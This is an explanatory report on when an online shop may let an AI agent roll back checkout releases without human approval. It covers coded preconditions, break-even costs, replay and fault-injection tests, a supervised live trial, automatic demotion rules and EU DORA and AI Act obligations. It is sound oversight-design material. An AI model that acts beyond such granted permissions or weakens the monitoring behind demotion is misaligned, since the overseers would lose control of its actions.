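The shop first writes the permission. The agent may return checkout to the previous version if

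- errors began within 15 minutes of a checkout release;
- nobody has released another version of checkout since;
- the previous version ran normally for at least a day;
- the release contained no security fix;
- checkout has enough spare capacity for the rollback at current traffic;
- nobody else is changing checkout.

Ordinary code checks these conditions immediately before the rollback. The agent gets one attempt, and if errors continue, it hands the incident over to the on-call engineer. About eight incidents a month meet the conditions.

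#### The cost of a wrong action

Approval takes an average of 8 minutes, during which the shop loses $500 a minute, so asking first costs about $4,000 per incident. A wrong rollback costs $80,000 on average, because it delays the right repair and can disrupt orders. The break-even failure rate is

$4,000 / $80,000 = 5%

Below this rate, letting the agent act alone costs less than requiring approval. The calculation assumes that engineers would catch every wrong proposal, which favours keeping the approval step. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's approval study, the break-even rate would rise to about 37%. The shop would be foolish to accept an agent that is wrong so often, and should instead improve the review and keep the 5% limit.

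An average also hides the worst case. If one wrong rollback could permanently destroy order records, the shop should block that outcome in code or keep requiring approval, however good the average is.

#### Replay and fault injection

The shop replays 80 recorded incidents, each three times, and marks an incident as failed if any of the three runs fails. In 50 of the incidents, a rollback was the right repair. The other 30 look similar but had a different cause, such as a payment provider that failed just after a release. The agent proposes the right rollback in 46 of the 50 and hands over the other four, and it proposes no rollback in any of the other 30.

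This is a good result, but 30 clean look-alikes still allow an error rate of up to 9.5% on such incidents.

The shop next creates 20 kinds of fault on a copy of its system and runs three trials of each. It keeps simulated customers buying, restarts checkout after each repair, and checks whether anything else has changed. In some trials the previous image is missing, so the agent can't roll back and has to hand the incident over to a person.

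In two trials, the agent rolls back a release that had changed the format of the orders database. Checkout starts normally, but the old version can't read the newest orders. The shop adds a condition in ordinary code that forbids rollback after any database change. Because this changes the system, the shop repeats all 60 trials. The code blocks those rollbacks, the agent hands the incident to a person, and every trial passes.

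#### Supervised runs

For the live trial, the shop decides in advance to count the next 59 eligible incidents and to accept no failures. An incident fails if the agent's proposal was wrong or needed correcting, if the repair caused other damage, or if the fault returned within a week. An engineer who didn't approve the repair judges each incident. The shop also tests its approvers by occasionally sending them a proposal that is wrong but harmless.

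The trial takes more than seven months. Each incident comes from a different release, and none fails, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.95%. The shop can't claim a lower rate by counting the 60 staged trials, because testers chose those faults. The staged trials are useful because they cover rare situations, such as the database change, that might not occur in seven months of live incidents.

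The evidence just meets the limit. The shop expects 96 unattended rollbacks a year, which would save about $384,000 in waiting time. Wrong rollbacks would cost the same amount at a failure rate of 5%, and about $77,000 at 1%. The shop can reasonably grant the permission.

Taneja and Weber never let agents deploy software unattended, and they might object that a rollback is a kind of deployment. Their caution makes sense for new code, but the previous version of checkout has already run in production, and the shop can usually release version 2.5 again if the rollback was a mistake. The exception was the database change, which the permission now excludes.

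A named manager signs the decision to let an agent act without approval. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes a framework that keeps a separate autonomy level for each of an agent's skills. It also requires a recorded human authorisation, along with evidence, to raise a level, but it lowers the level automatically when quality drops. This difference is sensible because an unnecessary demotion causes some waiting, while a late one can lead to another outage.

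#### The demotion rule

The agent goes back to asking for approval before checkout rollbacks as soon as any of these happens:

1. One unattended rollback causes lasting damage or a new outage.
2. Two of the last 20 unattended rollbacks fail, by the same definition as in the trial.
3. The agent's model, instructions or tools change, or checkout's database or release process changes.

The agent loses permission to act alone, for all types of incident, if three of its repairs fail in one day or if the monitoring that would reveal a failure stops working.

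The second trigger rarely demotes a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 1.7% chance of failing two or more times in 20 rollbacks. At a failure rate of 10%, the chance is 61%, so the rule would miss some bad agents at first but probably catch them within a few months. Software applies the demotion immediately, but only a person can restore the permission, after finding the cause and rerunning the tests that the failure or change has put in doubt.

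### Legal requirements in the EU

A bank making the same decision would also have to follow the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most financial firms since January 17, 2025. Its technical standards cover all changes to software, hardware and security settings. Firms must test each change in a controlled way and prepare a fall-back in case it fails. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it or carry it out. For emergency changes, firms need procedures with adequate safeguards, and they must document, assess and approve the changes afterwards.

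These articles don't mention AI agents, so how they apply to an unattended rollback is a matter of interpretation. An agent that approves its own rollback would be hard to reconcile with the independence requirement. A bank could have an independent team approve each release together with its fall-back, so that the agent carries out an approved plan. It might also treat the rollback as an emergency change and have someone assess it afterwards. Either way, the bank would need a record of what the agent did and why.

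The standards also require firms to test and approve computer systems before use and after maintenance, with more testing for more critical systems, so a bank should probably retest its agent after changing the model. Test environments may normally hold only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised production data. Exceptions need approval and apply only to specific tests for limited periods. A bank that tests its agent by replaying old incidents would therefore have to remove customers' details from the logs or get approval for an exception.

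The EU's AI Act adds obligations for high-risk systems, but most have been delayed. An amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028.

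Critical digital infrastructure falls in the stand-alone group, but an AI system used there is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. It excludes systems that only improve service quality and operations, such as those that manage trouble tickets or predict network load. The shop's checkout agent is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk, and most agents that restart or roll back cloud software probably aren't either.

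An agent with control over physical safety could be treated differently. In a power-grid example in its draft guidelines, the European Commission excludes a system that warns operators of likely outages, partly because the system doesn't act by itself. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent that switches electrical loads without approval. The Commission describes its examples as non-exhaustive and open to updates, so an operator of such an agent should get legal advice before December 2027.
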